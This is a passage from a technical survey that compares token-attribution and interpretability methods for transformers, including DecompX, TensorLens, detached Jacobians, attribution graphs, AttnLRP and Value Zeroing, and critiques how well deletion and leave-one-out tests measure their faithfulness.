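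DecompX leads on all four tasks by a wide margin. It also did best when the researchers kept only the tokens each method ranked as most important and masked the rest. With 10% of the tokens left, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.9% by 2.6 points with DecompX, 7.3 points with the next-best vector-based method, and 15.6 points with the best gradient-based method. In a third test, a new BERT model trained on only the top 20% of each review's tokens reached 92.2% accuracy with tokens chosen by DecompX and 88.3% with tokens chosen by ALTI.

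The rows with parts removed suggest that carrying vectors explains only a small part of DecompX's lead. Without the classifier, DecompX scores each token by the length of its final vector, so it differs from the extended GlobEnc mainly in how it combines the layers. In this comparison, carrying vectors raises the score by 0.026 to 0.058 on three tasks and lowers it by 0.038 on SST-2. Adding the classifier then raises the score by 0.07 to 0.34. Most of the lead therefore comes from explaining the predicted class, which is also what the test measures. DecompX still has to carry vectors to do this, because a classifier can't be applied to a table of lengths.

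The MLP block made a clear difference on every task except QNLI, and leaving out the biases slightly improved the score on three of the four tasks. These results come from English text classification with BERT, apart from similar tests with RoBERTa. Modarressi and colleagues did not have the resources to test larger models such as GPT-2 and T5.

### How TensorLens builds a matrix for each component

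TensorLens, which Atad and colleagues published in January 2026, computes the linear map itself instead of only its effect on the tokens at hand. For $n$ tokens with $d$ dimensions each, the method stacks all the vectors into one long list of $nd$ numbers. Every component of the model then becomes a matrix that acts on this list:

| Component | Matrix |
|---|---|
| Attention | $\mathcal A = \sum_h \left(W_V^h W_O^h\right)^\top \otimes A^h$ |
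| Layer normalisation | $\mathcal N = \left[\left(I_d - \tfrac1d \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\right]^\top \otimes \mathrm{diag}(1/\sigma)$ |
| MLP block | $\mathcal M = \left(W_2^\top \otimes I_n\right)\Psi\left(W_1^\top \otimes I_n\right)$ |
| Residual connection around a component $\mathcal G$ | $I + \mathcal G$ |

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left matrix with that entry times the right matrix. The left factor acts on the dimensions and the right factor acts on the tokens. In the attention matrix, the right factor is the attention weights $A^h$, so information moves between tokens. In the normalisation matrix, the right factor is diagonal, so it only rescales each token. The diagonal matrix $\Psi$ holds the activation ratio of every hidden unit at every position.

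Multiplying these matrices gives one matrix per layer, with the first operation on the right:

$$\mathcal T_{\text{post-norm}} = \mathcal N_2(\mathcal M + I)\,\mathcal N_1(\mathcal A + I), \qquad \mathcal T_{\text{pre-norm}} = (I + \mathcal M\mathcal N_2)(I + \mathcal A\mathcal N_1)$$

The product of all the layers' matrices, $\mathcal T = \mathcal T^{(L)}\cdots\mathcal T^{(1)}$, represents the whole model. A separate term accounts for the biases.

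The product has the form of rollout, but each entry of rollout's table is now a block of $d \times d$ numbers. If $x_j$ is the input vector of token $j$ and $y_i$ the final vector at position $i$, then, apart from biases:

$$y_i = \sum_j \mathcal T_{ij}\,x_j$$

A table with one number per pair of tokens would be enough for a single attention head, because the operator's block for each pair is the same matrix scaled by an attention weight, $\alpha_{i,j}W$. With two heads, each block becomes $\alpha^1_{i,j}W^1 + \alpha^2_{i,j}W^2$. If the first head copies whether a noun is singular and the second copies its gender, the block for one pair may carry mostly the first kind of information and the block for another mostly the second. A single number per pair cannot express that difference. The MLP adds further variation because its activation ratios differ between positions.

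### Three ways to reduce the operator to a map

A reader still needs a table of tokens by tokens, so Atad and colleagues propose three ways to turn each block into a number:

| Score | Formula | What the scores in a row add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the block | $\lVert \mathcal T_{ij} \rVert$ | nothing in particular |
| Projection onto the final vector | $y_i^\top \mathcal T_{ij}\,x_j$ | $\lVert y_i \rVert^2$, apart from biases |
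| Effect on the score of answer $c$ | $e_c^\top \mathcal T_{ij}\,x_j$ | the score of $c$, apart from biases |

Here $e_c$ is the vector that the output layer uses to score $c$. The first version leaves out the token's own vector. If a block passes on only the first dimension and the token's vector is (0, 1), the token contributes nothing, but the first version still scores it as high as any other token with the same block. The second version is the whole-model equivalent of Cunningham and Muça Cirone's one-layer contribution weights before division by $\lVert y_i\rVert^2$. It did better than the first in deletion tests on encoders.

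Only the third version explains a particular answer, and it is close to DecompX. The product $\mathcal T_{ij}\,x_j$ is the vector that DecompX without biases carries from token $j$ to position $i$. The matrices therefore add little to the vectors for explaining one prediction, but they can also act on other inputs.

### Memory and the patched model

For BERT-base and a text of 128 tokens, the full operator has $98{,}304^2$ entries, or about 9.7 billion. Storing them at four bytes each takes 39 gigabytes for one text.

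Atad and colleagues patch the model so that they don't have to multiply such matrices. They run it once, save the attention weights, activation ratios and normalisation scales, and replace the corresponding calculations with these saved values, which makes the model linear. The patched model's Jacobian, the table of all derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, is exactly $\mathcal T$, and standard software can compute it. A map usually needs only one output position, which reduces the example to 75 million entries, or about 0.3 gigabytes. For the full operator, they can instead run the patched model once for every dimension of every token, which would take 98,304 runs here. Even with these shortcuts, they tested only models of up to about a billion parameters and texts of moderate length.

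### The relation test on Pythia-1B

The researchers tested whether the operator describes more than a single input, using relations such as the one between a profession and a workplace. Hernandez and colleagues had shown in 2024 that one linear map can often take a subject, such as "teacher", to the object the model would name, such as "school". They estimated this map from the model's ordinary Jacobian with respect to the subject.

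Atad and colleagues instead averaged the TensorLens operators and bias terms from three example sentences per relation. They applied the average to new subjects and counted how often it produced the same top answer as Pythia-1B. Over six random splits of the data, the averaged operator matched the model's top answer more often than Hernandez and colleagues' method did on most relations. On a few, such as guessing a typical age from an occupation, both methods were close to chance.

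The result shows that frozen operators from sentences of the same form have something in common, but it is weaker evidence that TensorLens is the better approximation in general. Averaging works only if all the sentences have the same number of tokens, so the researchers discarded sentences of other lengths. They also kept only test cases where the correct object was among the model's top 20 predictions. To make the two methods comparable, they started the rival method from the input embeddings, although it was developed for vectors from inside the model. The test compares whole answers and does not measure how much of an answer the operator attributes to each word.

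### The same operator in larger models

Golden independently showed in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) that the construction also fits current decoders. Golden treats the attention weights, normalisation scales and activation ratios as constants when computing derivatives, which gives a "detached Jacobian" with one matrix per input token. For models of the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters, the detached Jacobian reproduced the final vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. In an earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden also applied the method to a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Many of these models have no biases in their linear layers, so there is no separate bias term.

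The calculation took about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B. Longer texts require an approximation that finds only the strongest directions of each matrix. Golden used this approximation to handle texts of up to a little over 400 tokens on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Golden found that the matrices had low stable rank, a measure that is 1 if a matrix passes on a single direction and rises as more directions matter. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

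Golden also used the operators to steer models. In one example, Golden computed an operator in a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed it into Qwen 3 8B's processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model then described the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the operators capture meaning. But there are only three such examples, and while they show that an operator contains the predicted concept, they don't show that it credits each word correctly.

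### Exact at one input, wrong beside it

An error of $10^{-13}$ confirms the arithmetic, but it is little evidence that the attribution is right, because many different operators reproduce the same output. For example, assigning the matrix $y\,x_1^\top/\lVert x_1\rVert^2$ to the first token and the zero matrix to every other token also returns $y$ exactly, but credits the first token with the entire output.

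Real methods also involve this choice, in a milder form. In Llama's gated MLP units, Golden freezes the activated factor, the gate, so a token that affects the unit only through the gate gets no credit. Freezing the other factor instead would reproduce the output equally well, but that token would get credit and a token that acts only through the other factor would get none.

The frozen operator also differs from the model's true derivative. If the model is written as $F(x) = \mathcal T(x)\,x$, a small change $\delta$ in the input has two effects:

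$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) \approx \mathcal T(x)\,\delta + \left(\text{change in } \mathcal T\right)x$$

Freezing removes the second term. GELU shows how much this matters for a single hidden unit:

| Input of the unit | Frozen ratio | True derivative |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

At an input of −1, the frozen ratio gives even the wrong sign for the change in the unit's output. If the input rises to −0.9, the ratio predicts that the output will rise from −0.159 to −0.143, but it actually falls to −0.166.

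Golden's comparison shows the same conflict for whole models. The ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input was far from the real output. The two would match if doubling the input always doubled the output, but normalisation and attention do not scale this way. In a transformer, no single matrix of derivatives can both predict small changes, as the ordinary Jacobian does, and reproduce the output, as the detached one does.

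Atad and colleagues nevertheless describe TensorLens as a local approximation of the model and support this with an error bound. If the input $X$ changes by $\epsilon$, they prove that:

$$\left\lVert \mathcal T_X(X+\epsilon) - F(X+\epsilon)\right\rVert \le \lVert \mathcal T_X\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert + \left\lVert F(X+\epsilon) - F(X)\right\rVert$$

The inequality is correct, but it does not establish first-order accuracy. The error of a first-order approximation shrinks faster than the change itself, and halving a small change typically cuts the error to a quarter. Here, halving the change only halves the bound. The proof relies only on TensorLens being exact at $X$. Predicting no change would give an error of $\lVert F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\rVert$, which is the second term alone, so the bound for TensorLens is larger than this error. In the GELU example, predicting no change would have been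 three times as accurate.

The published upper bound on $\lVert\mathcal T_X\rVert$ is also far too large to be informative. It is a product of one factor per layer, and each factor grows with the number of heads and the square root of the text's length. Even if every weight matrix and normalisation had a norm of 1, the bound for BERT-base with 128 tokens would exceed $10^{29}$.

Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input for which it was computed and changes greatly a short distance away. Golden argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always whole tokens, never points in between. But this also means that any change to a text is a large one. The operator therefore doesn't hold for the input left after removing a word such as "key", so it can't show how the model would have responded without it.

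### What frozen attention leaves out

Much of the missing term comes from changes in the attention weights. Suppose a head gives each of two tokens a weight of 0.5. Before weighting, the first token raises an answer's score by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so the head's total effect is zero. If an earlier word changes the first token's key so that it matches the query better, raising its attention score by 1 before the softmax, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the total effect rises to 0.46. A frozen operator predicts no change, because it keeps the old weights and the two tokens' values are the same.

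Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, give an exact formula for this effect. For a single head, they calculate how the output at position $i$ responds to a small change in the vector $x_j$ at position $j$. The derivative is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Formula | What the change in $x_j$ affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value transport | $\alpha_{i,j}\,W$ | what token $j$ supplies |
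| Query gating, only if $j = i$ | $W\,C_i\,S^\top$ | where position $i$ directs its attention |
| Key gating | $\alpha_{i,j}\,W\,(x_j - m_i)\,(S^\top x_i)^\top$ | how much attention token $j$ attracts |

$W$ combines the value and output projections, and $S$ combines the query and key projections. The vector $m_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the attended vectors, and $C_i$ is their covariance, which measures how much they differ. DecompX, TensorLens and Golden's detached Jacobian keep value transport but leave out both kinds of gating.

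The formula also shows that dropping the gating is harmless when all the attended vectors are identical, because $C_i$ and $x_j - m_i are then zero and shifting attention between the vectors changes nothing. The omission matters most when a head favors one token over others with very different content, which is also when a reader would most want to know why.

Do and Thai then looked for changes that shrink if attention stays fixed but grow once it can respond, and found them in all four models they examined, which are small members of the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 families. At one point in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional space in which every direction shrank with fixed attention and grew with full attention. The most extreme reversal they report required query gating and key gating together. The two effects therefore do not simply add up, and a method for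 crediting tokens for steering attention would need another rule for dividing joint effects.

It is still unclear how often this distorts a contribution map. A random search in GPT-2 Medium found no reversal within its budget, so the affected directions are uncommon there. The comparison across models used only two prompts per model. The study also examined tiny changes to vectors within one layer, whereas a contribution map relates whole words to the final output.

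### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes the same parts of the model, but to show the intermediate steps between the input and the answer, not just the words that mattered. It trains a second network to imitate the MLP blocks with a large set of features, of which only about a hundred are active at any position. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this word begins with D".

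The graph for a given prompt has nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the possible answers and error terms for what the imitation of the model misses. With attention weights and normalisation scales frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each edge gives the size of one contribution, summed over all the residual and attention paths between its two nodes. If one path carries $v$ and another $-v$, the two cancel within the edge, as they do in the model.

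To find out how strongly a node influences the answer through other features, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table, the influence over paths of every length is:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

This is close to rollout, with features in place of token positions, and it again loses the signs of effects. If a word activates one feature that raises the answer's score by 2 and another that lowers it by 2, its net effect is zero, but both paths count towards its influence. Ameisen and colleagues use these scores mainly to decide which nodes to keep. Their default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

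They tested the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model. When they switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's influence scores ranked the effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. They also compared how changes spread through the frozen imitation and the real model. The results had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A frozen model can therefore predict a change's effect on the next layer reasonably well but its effect many layers later poorly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making such graphs of open-weight models and describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps.

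One of the paper's examples shows what a graph can miss when attention is frozen. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the small model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph traces the three letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects where the model attends, which their graph does not include. They checked the graph by suppressing features and watching the answer change. But they kept the attention weights fixed here too, so the checks could not show what "National" does.

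## What faithfulness tests show

Researchers have tested whole-model maps on image classifiers, BERT and, more recently, decoders. Rollout does fairly well on image classifiers, but it ranks tokens worse than chance on LLaMA 2. The decoder tests show that how a map combines layers can matter far more than which components it includes.

### Deletion tests up to 2024

Chefer and colleagues introduced their relevance-based method in 2021 and tested it on ViT-Base with the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They masked between 10% and 90% of each image's pixels, starting with either the highest- or lowest-scoring, and measured how often the model still chose the right class. The table gives the area under each accuracy curve, in percent.

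| Map | Highest-scoring first (lower is better) | Lowest-scoring first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer only | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Relevance-based method, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Relevance-based method, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |

Combining the layers clearly helps when the scores are plain attention weights. With the better scores, multiplying in the other eleven layers improves the results by only 1 to 2 points over using the last layer alone. This fits Cui and Fan's later finding that the products in gradient-weighted maps of ViT are too small to have much effect.

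*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to a large decoder. Their own method, also called AttnLRP, is a form of relevance propagation that doesn't hold the attention weights fixed. Where an attention weight multiplies a value vector, each receives half of the relevance, and the weight's half continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. A token can therefore get credit for attracting or directing attention, which all the maps in the previous section leave out.

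They replaced tokens in both orders and measured the area between the two curves:

$$F = \text{area}_{\text{least relevant first}} - \text{area}_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

A random ranking scores about 0. CP-LRP, in the table below, is a 2022 version of relevance propagation that sends all relevance through the value vectors and treats the attention weights as constants.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia |
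|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout (GAE) | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Rollout's negative scores mean that deleting its lowest-ranked tokens did more damage than deleting its highest-ranked ones. Reversing a ranking flips the sign of this measure, so rollout's reversed ranking would have scored +3.49 on Wikipedia, not far below integrated gradients. Poor settings are an unlikely cause, because Achtibat and colleagues first tuned them on part of the data.

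They don't explain the reversal, but the causal mask is a likely reason. With the mask, rollout gives most of the credit to the beginning of the text, while the next word usually depends most on the words just before it. Rollout scores well above chance on ViT, which has no causal mask.

A test on question answering suggests that rollout has problems beyond the causal mask. For questions that the model answered correctly, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring token was part of the passage's marked answer. On Mixtral 8x7B, a decoder, it was in 5% of cases for rollout, 3% for random scores, 91% for GAE and 96% for AttnLRP. On Flan-T5-XL, it was in 2% of cases for rollout, 3% for random scores, and 94% for both GAE and AttnLRP. Flan-T5 reads the passage with an encoder, which has no causal mask, so rollout must fail there for another reason. One possible reason is that rollout's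 rows converge with depth, which happens in encoders too.

AttnLRP's large lead over CP-LRP on ViT came mostly from an extra propagation rule that Achtibat and colleagues added for image models to reduce noise in the maps. When they gave CP-LRP the same rule, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, almost as high as AttnLRP's. On LLaMA 2, where neither method used the extra rule, AttnLRP had a clear lead.

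### Multiplying the layers or averaging them

Rollout differs from GAE and AttnLRP in several ways, so we can't tell from these results which difference causes its failure. In 2026, Atad and colleagues compared TensorLens with eight maps that come closer to separating the causes. These maps use four layer scores, ranging from plain attention weights to GlobEnc, each once with the layers multiplied, as in rollout, and once with the layers averaged.

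The test masks up to 30% of the tokens, highest-scoring first, and measures the squared change in the final vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. A larger change is better. The test used three models that predict the next word and 128-token passages from Wikipedia. GlobEnc doesn't fit the layer design of Pythia and Phi-1.5.

| Scores within a layer | Pythia-1B, multiplied | Pythia-1B, averaged | Pico-570M, multiplied | Pico-570M, averaged | Phi-1.5, multiplied | Phi-1.5, averaged |
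|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.306 | 3.483 | 0.030 | 0.211 | 0.079 | 0.864 |
| Vector lengths | 0.213 | 3.650 | 0.014 | 0.220 | 0.067 | 0.905 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual and normalisation | 0.233 | 3.708 | 0.090 | 0.222 | 0.053 | 0.934 |
| GlobEnc | – | – | 0.036 | 0.225 | – | – |
| TensorLens | 3.603–3.708 | – | 0.220–0.223 | – | 0.886–0.892 | – |

On Pythia, averaging plain attention weights instead of multiplying them raises the score more than elevenfold. Adding the value vectors, the residual connection and normalisation to the average raises it by only another 6%. TensorLens, which also includes the MLP blocks, does no better than the best average on any of the three models. The results look similar, though less extreme, when measured by the change in the predicted word's probability. On Pythia, the change is 0.035 to 0.044 for the multiplied maps, 0.141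 to 0.148 for the averages and 0.146 to 0.147 for TensorLens.

TensorLens also multiplies layers, but as full operators instead of tables of positive shares, so it would be wrong to conclude that layers should never be multiplied. Averaging the layers avoids rollout's drift towards the first token, but it can't trace information from "key" through the position of "cabinets". The success of averaging here suggests that the test hardly depends on such paths.

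Better layer scores didn't reliably improve the product. In Atad and colleagues' tests, including the measured residual and normalisation raised the score on Pico from 0.014 to 0.090, but made little difference on Pythia and lowered the score on Phi-1.5. Herasimchyk and colleagues, by contrast, removed most of rollout's error in decoders by measuring the residual share. The two studies measured that share differently, and Herasimchyk and colleagues compared average profiles over positions, whereas Atad and colleagues compared rankings of the tokens in single texts.

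Atad and colleagues call the decoder results inconclusive. They suggest that models trained to predict the next word depend mostly on nearby words, which makes deletion tests less informative for them. In a 128-token passage, masking 30% removes 38 tokens. If a map ranks the most recent words first, the test deletes the end of the passage and changes the prediction a great deal, whether or not the map has identified the words that mattered most. The eight baselines don't include a ranking by position alone, with the last token first, which would show how much of the 3.7 on Pythia comes from this effect.

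Atad and colleagues' results for sentiment support the explanation. They tested ModernBERT, a recent encoder, and a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, a decoder. The models had to judge whole film reviews, in which the relevant words can be anywhere.

| Map | ModernBERT | Gemma 3 270M |
|---|---|---|
| Four multiplied maps | 0.050–0.066 | 0.014–0.019 |
| Four averaged maps | 0.069–0.077 | 0.020–0.024 |
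| TensorLens, size of each block | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| TensorLens, projection onto the final vector | 0.112 | 0.049 |

Averaging still beats multiplying for each of the four layer scores on both models, but by much less than on Pythia. The full operator now has a real advantage, and on Gemma 3 it scores twice as high as the best average. The near tie on Pythia, Pico and Phi-1.5 therefore seems to come from the next-word task rather than from the decoder design. The components missing from the simpler maps matter when the task draws on the whole text.

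The results on the older models are similar. On BERT, with film reviews, the projection version of TensorLens scored 0.158, the version based on block size scored 0.101, and every other map scored less than 0.09. On DeiT-Base, an image classifier similar to ViT, the corresponding scores were 0.82, 0.66 and less than 0.6. The projection version has some advantage by design, because it scores each token by its contribution to the same final vector that the test measures.

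Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, had already blamed the way layers combine for the poor results of text-based methods on image classifiers. They found that multiplying small numbers over many layers leaves a map that is almost entirely zero, a problem they call vanishing attributions. ALTI had this problem on ViT-Base, where it did worse than random scores, but it was competitive on EVA Large, a stronger image classifier. GlobEnc had the problem on EVA Large but not on ViT-Base. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

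Their remedy is to add instead of multiply. Let $f_l$ be the part of the model from layer $l$ to the output, $x_l$ the vectors that enter it, and $A$ any method that explains the output in terms of those vectors. PLUS applies the method once from every layer and adds up the maps. SkipPLUS leaves out the first half of the $L$ layers:

$$\text{SkipPLUS} = \sum_{l=\lceil L/2\rceil}^{L-1} A(f_l)(x_l)$$

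For a 12-layer model, this means adding six maps, each of which treats the vectors entering one of the last six layers as if they were the input. Mehri and colleagues observed that DecompX gives noisy maps when it starts from the first layers and clearer ones when it starts later. On 5,000 ImageNet images and a set of bone X-rays, DecompX with SkipPLUS did better than plain DecompX and every other method they tested, with one exception. When they inserted patches into an empty image on EVA Large, it came close to the best method.

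Because SkipPLUS leaves out the early layers, it credits everything in a later vector to the patch at its own position, as Cui and Fan's method does. Misplaced credit may do little harm in a picture, where neighbouring patches often belong to the same object, but in a sentence the credit could move from "key" to "cabinets". Mehri and colleagues list text models as future work, so the benefit for language is untested.

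### Removing a token inside the model

Instead of masking a word in the input, a tester can remove its contribution at one point inside the network. Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, does this layer by layer:

1. Run the model normally and save the vector $\tilde x_i$ that leaves the layer at position $i$.
2. Set the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head of that layer. Keep all queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
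3. Recalculate the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, normalisation and MLP block. This gives a changed vector $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$.
4. Record how far the direction of the vector has moved: $C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde x_i^{\neg j}, \tilde x_i)$.
5. Repeat for every token $j$, then combine the layers' tables by rollout if a map of the whole model is needed.

Value Zeroing recalculates the activation function, so it needs no rule for dividing a hidden unit's output. In the earlier example of "not good", removing the contribution of "not" would switch the unit back on, so Value Zeroing would measure the effect that the ratio rule leaves out. It can't measure a token's effect on the attention weights, because Mohebbi and colleagues deliberately keep them fixed to preserve the pattern of mixing the model used.

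One test of the scores used sentences in which only one word determines the grammatically correct answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the choice between "do" and "does" depends on "pictures". The test used 4,276 such examples from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical contrasts, with half for fine-tuning and half for testing. BERT chose the right form 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after it, so it must have used the deciding word somehow.

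Raw attention weights identified the deciding word less well than random scores did. Scores based on vector lengths did much better. Adding the residual connection and only the first normalisation made the scores worse again, as in the GlobEnc experiments, and wrongly suggested that BERT doesn't use the word. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the deciding word more credit than the other ways of scoring how tokens mix.

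A good score for a single layer should also match the information in that layer. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict from the masked position's vector whether the missing word was singular or plural. They then compared how well the classifiers did at each layer with the importance each method assigned to the deciding word. The rank correlation was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for vector lengths and 0.10 for attention weights. For three gradient methods it was between −0.86 and −0.97, because they assign importance to the deciding word mostly in the early layers, while the information at the masked position increases with depth.

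To test whole-model maps, researchers removed one input word at a time and correlated the drop in the model's confidence with each map's scores. All the maps in the table combine layers by rollout.

| Scores within a layer | BERT before fine-tuning | BERT after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual and first normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
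| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing ranks first, though even its correlations are modest. One reason may be that a rank correlation counts every word in the sentence. Most words hardly affect the choice between "do" and "does", so their order is largely noise. The test also resembles Value Zeroing, since both remove something and measure the change.

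GlobEnc's result is more surprising because the method agreed closely with gradient saliency in Modarressi and colleagues' tests. Here, its scores show no positive relation to the effect of removing a word. The tasks differ, but the contrast shows that agreement with saliency can be weak evidence of agreement with an intervention.

### Does a highlighted token support the answer?

Deletion tests usually average over many tokens, which can hide an error in the one that a reader notices first. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check only the token with the largest score, positive or negative. If $w$ is its score and $\Delta$ is the fall in the model's confidence when they remove it, then the map fails on that example when the signs disagree:

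$$\text{violation if}\quad w\,\Delta < 0$$

Suppose a model predicts that a review is positive, and a map gives its highest score to the word "horrible". Removing the word makes the model more confident, so $\Delta$ is negative. The word counted against the prediction, even though its high score makes it look like support.

They ran the test on VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about pictures. The table shows the share of violations, averaged over both models and two datasets, and the average drop in confidence when they removed the highest-scoring 5% to 50% of the tokens.

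| Method | Violations (lower is better) | Drop in confidence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Vector lengths, last layer | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.9% | 0.120 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 28.7% | 0.127 |
| Relevance-based method of Chefer and colleagues | 26.5% | 0.194 |
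| GAE | 21.2% | 0.318 |

Rollout's top token worked against the answer almost as often as a randomly chosen one. This test adds information to the usual measure, as the second column shows. Attention weights do nearly five times as well as random scores on that measure, but only slightly better at picking a top token that supports the answer.

Neither rollout nor GAE can mark a word as opposing the answer, but GAE has less than half as many violations as rollout. GAE does better because it discards contributions with a negative gradient before choosing the top token, while rollout uses no information about the answer.

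To separate the effects of the gradient's sign and size, Liu and colleagues tested simplified versions on a visual question-answering dataset. Attention weights alone had a violation rate of 40%. Multiplying them by only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 27%, by only its size to 25%, and by the full gradient to 6%. They also found that adding layers to simpler attention models made violations more common for almost all methods.

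The test treats a drop of 0.001 in confidence the same as a drop of 0.5, so when a model's answer hardly depends on any single token, the sign of the change may be little more than noise. This weakness could partly explain the high rates in the table.

### How far the tests can be trusted

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that these measures rank the methods in different orders, so they can't all capture the same property. For BERT classifiers trained on film reviews, the paper compares each map with leave-one-out, the change in the model's score when a single token is masked. It also measures the gap between the two deletion curves, as in the AttnLRP study.

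| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: gap between curves | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: gap between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the larger gap. On the longer IMDB reviews, CP-LRP does better on both measures. With LLaMA 2, by contrast, AttnLRP did clearly better on the same kind of reviews. Whether sending relevance through the attention weights helps therefore depends on the model and the measure.

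Rollout does better than integrated gradients in the deletion test here, again the reverse of the result on LLaMA 2. But the two versions of rollout may differ. The formula that You and colleagues give multiplies the attention matrices without adding the identity matrix, so it leaves out the residual connection.

Leave-one-out has a smaller gap than both relevance methods, although it measures real effects on the model. Redundant words would explain this. Leave-one-out ranks both "superb" and "wonderful" in the earlier example near the bottom, but a deletion test removes many words together, so a map scores better if it ranks both near the top. On IMDB, where reviews are long and contain more redundancy, leave-one-out has less than half the gap of the relevance methods. A map can't perfectly match both leave-one-out and the deletion test, because they measure different things.

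You and colleagues also found an objection to AttnLRP that no deletion test would reveal. Its scores can depend on how a programmer writes down a calculation. Take the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the result depends on which multiplication comes first:

| Order of calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
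|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Leave-one-out gives each number a score of 24 in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. The effect was also tested in a trained network, using two versions of a small image classifier without a softmax. The versions share weights and compute the same function, but perform the operations in a different order. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

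A similar problem affects the rule for the softmax. If $x_i$ is an attention score before the softmax, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R'_i$ the relevance that arrives at that weight, AttnLRP passes on:

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the first weight receives all the relevance, a total of 1. The tokens then receive relevance of 0.27 and 0. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights and the model's output unchanged, but the tokens now receive 0.54 and −0.27. Such shifts can occur in real models because a bias in the key projection adds the same amount to every score in a row.

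When You and colleagues switched off this softmax rule in one layer of BERT at a time, agreement with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers. On SST, switching it off worked best in layers 6 and 10. In the early layers, keeping the full AttnLRP rule sometimes worked better. This suggests that steering attention matters for the scores, but that a local approximation of the softmax measures it poorly.

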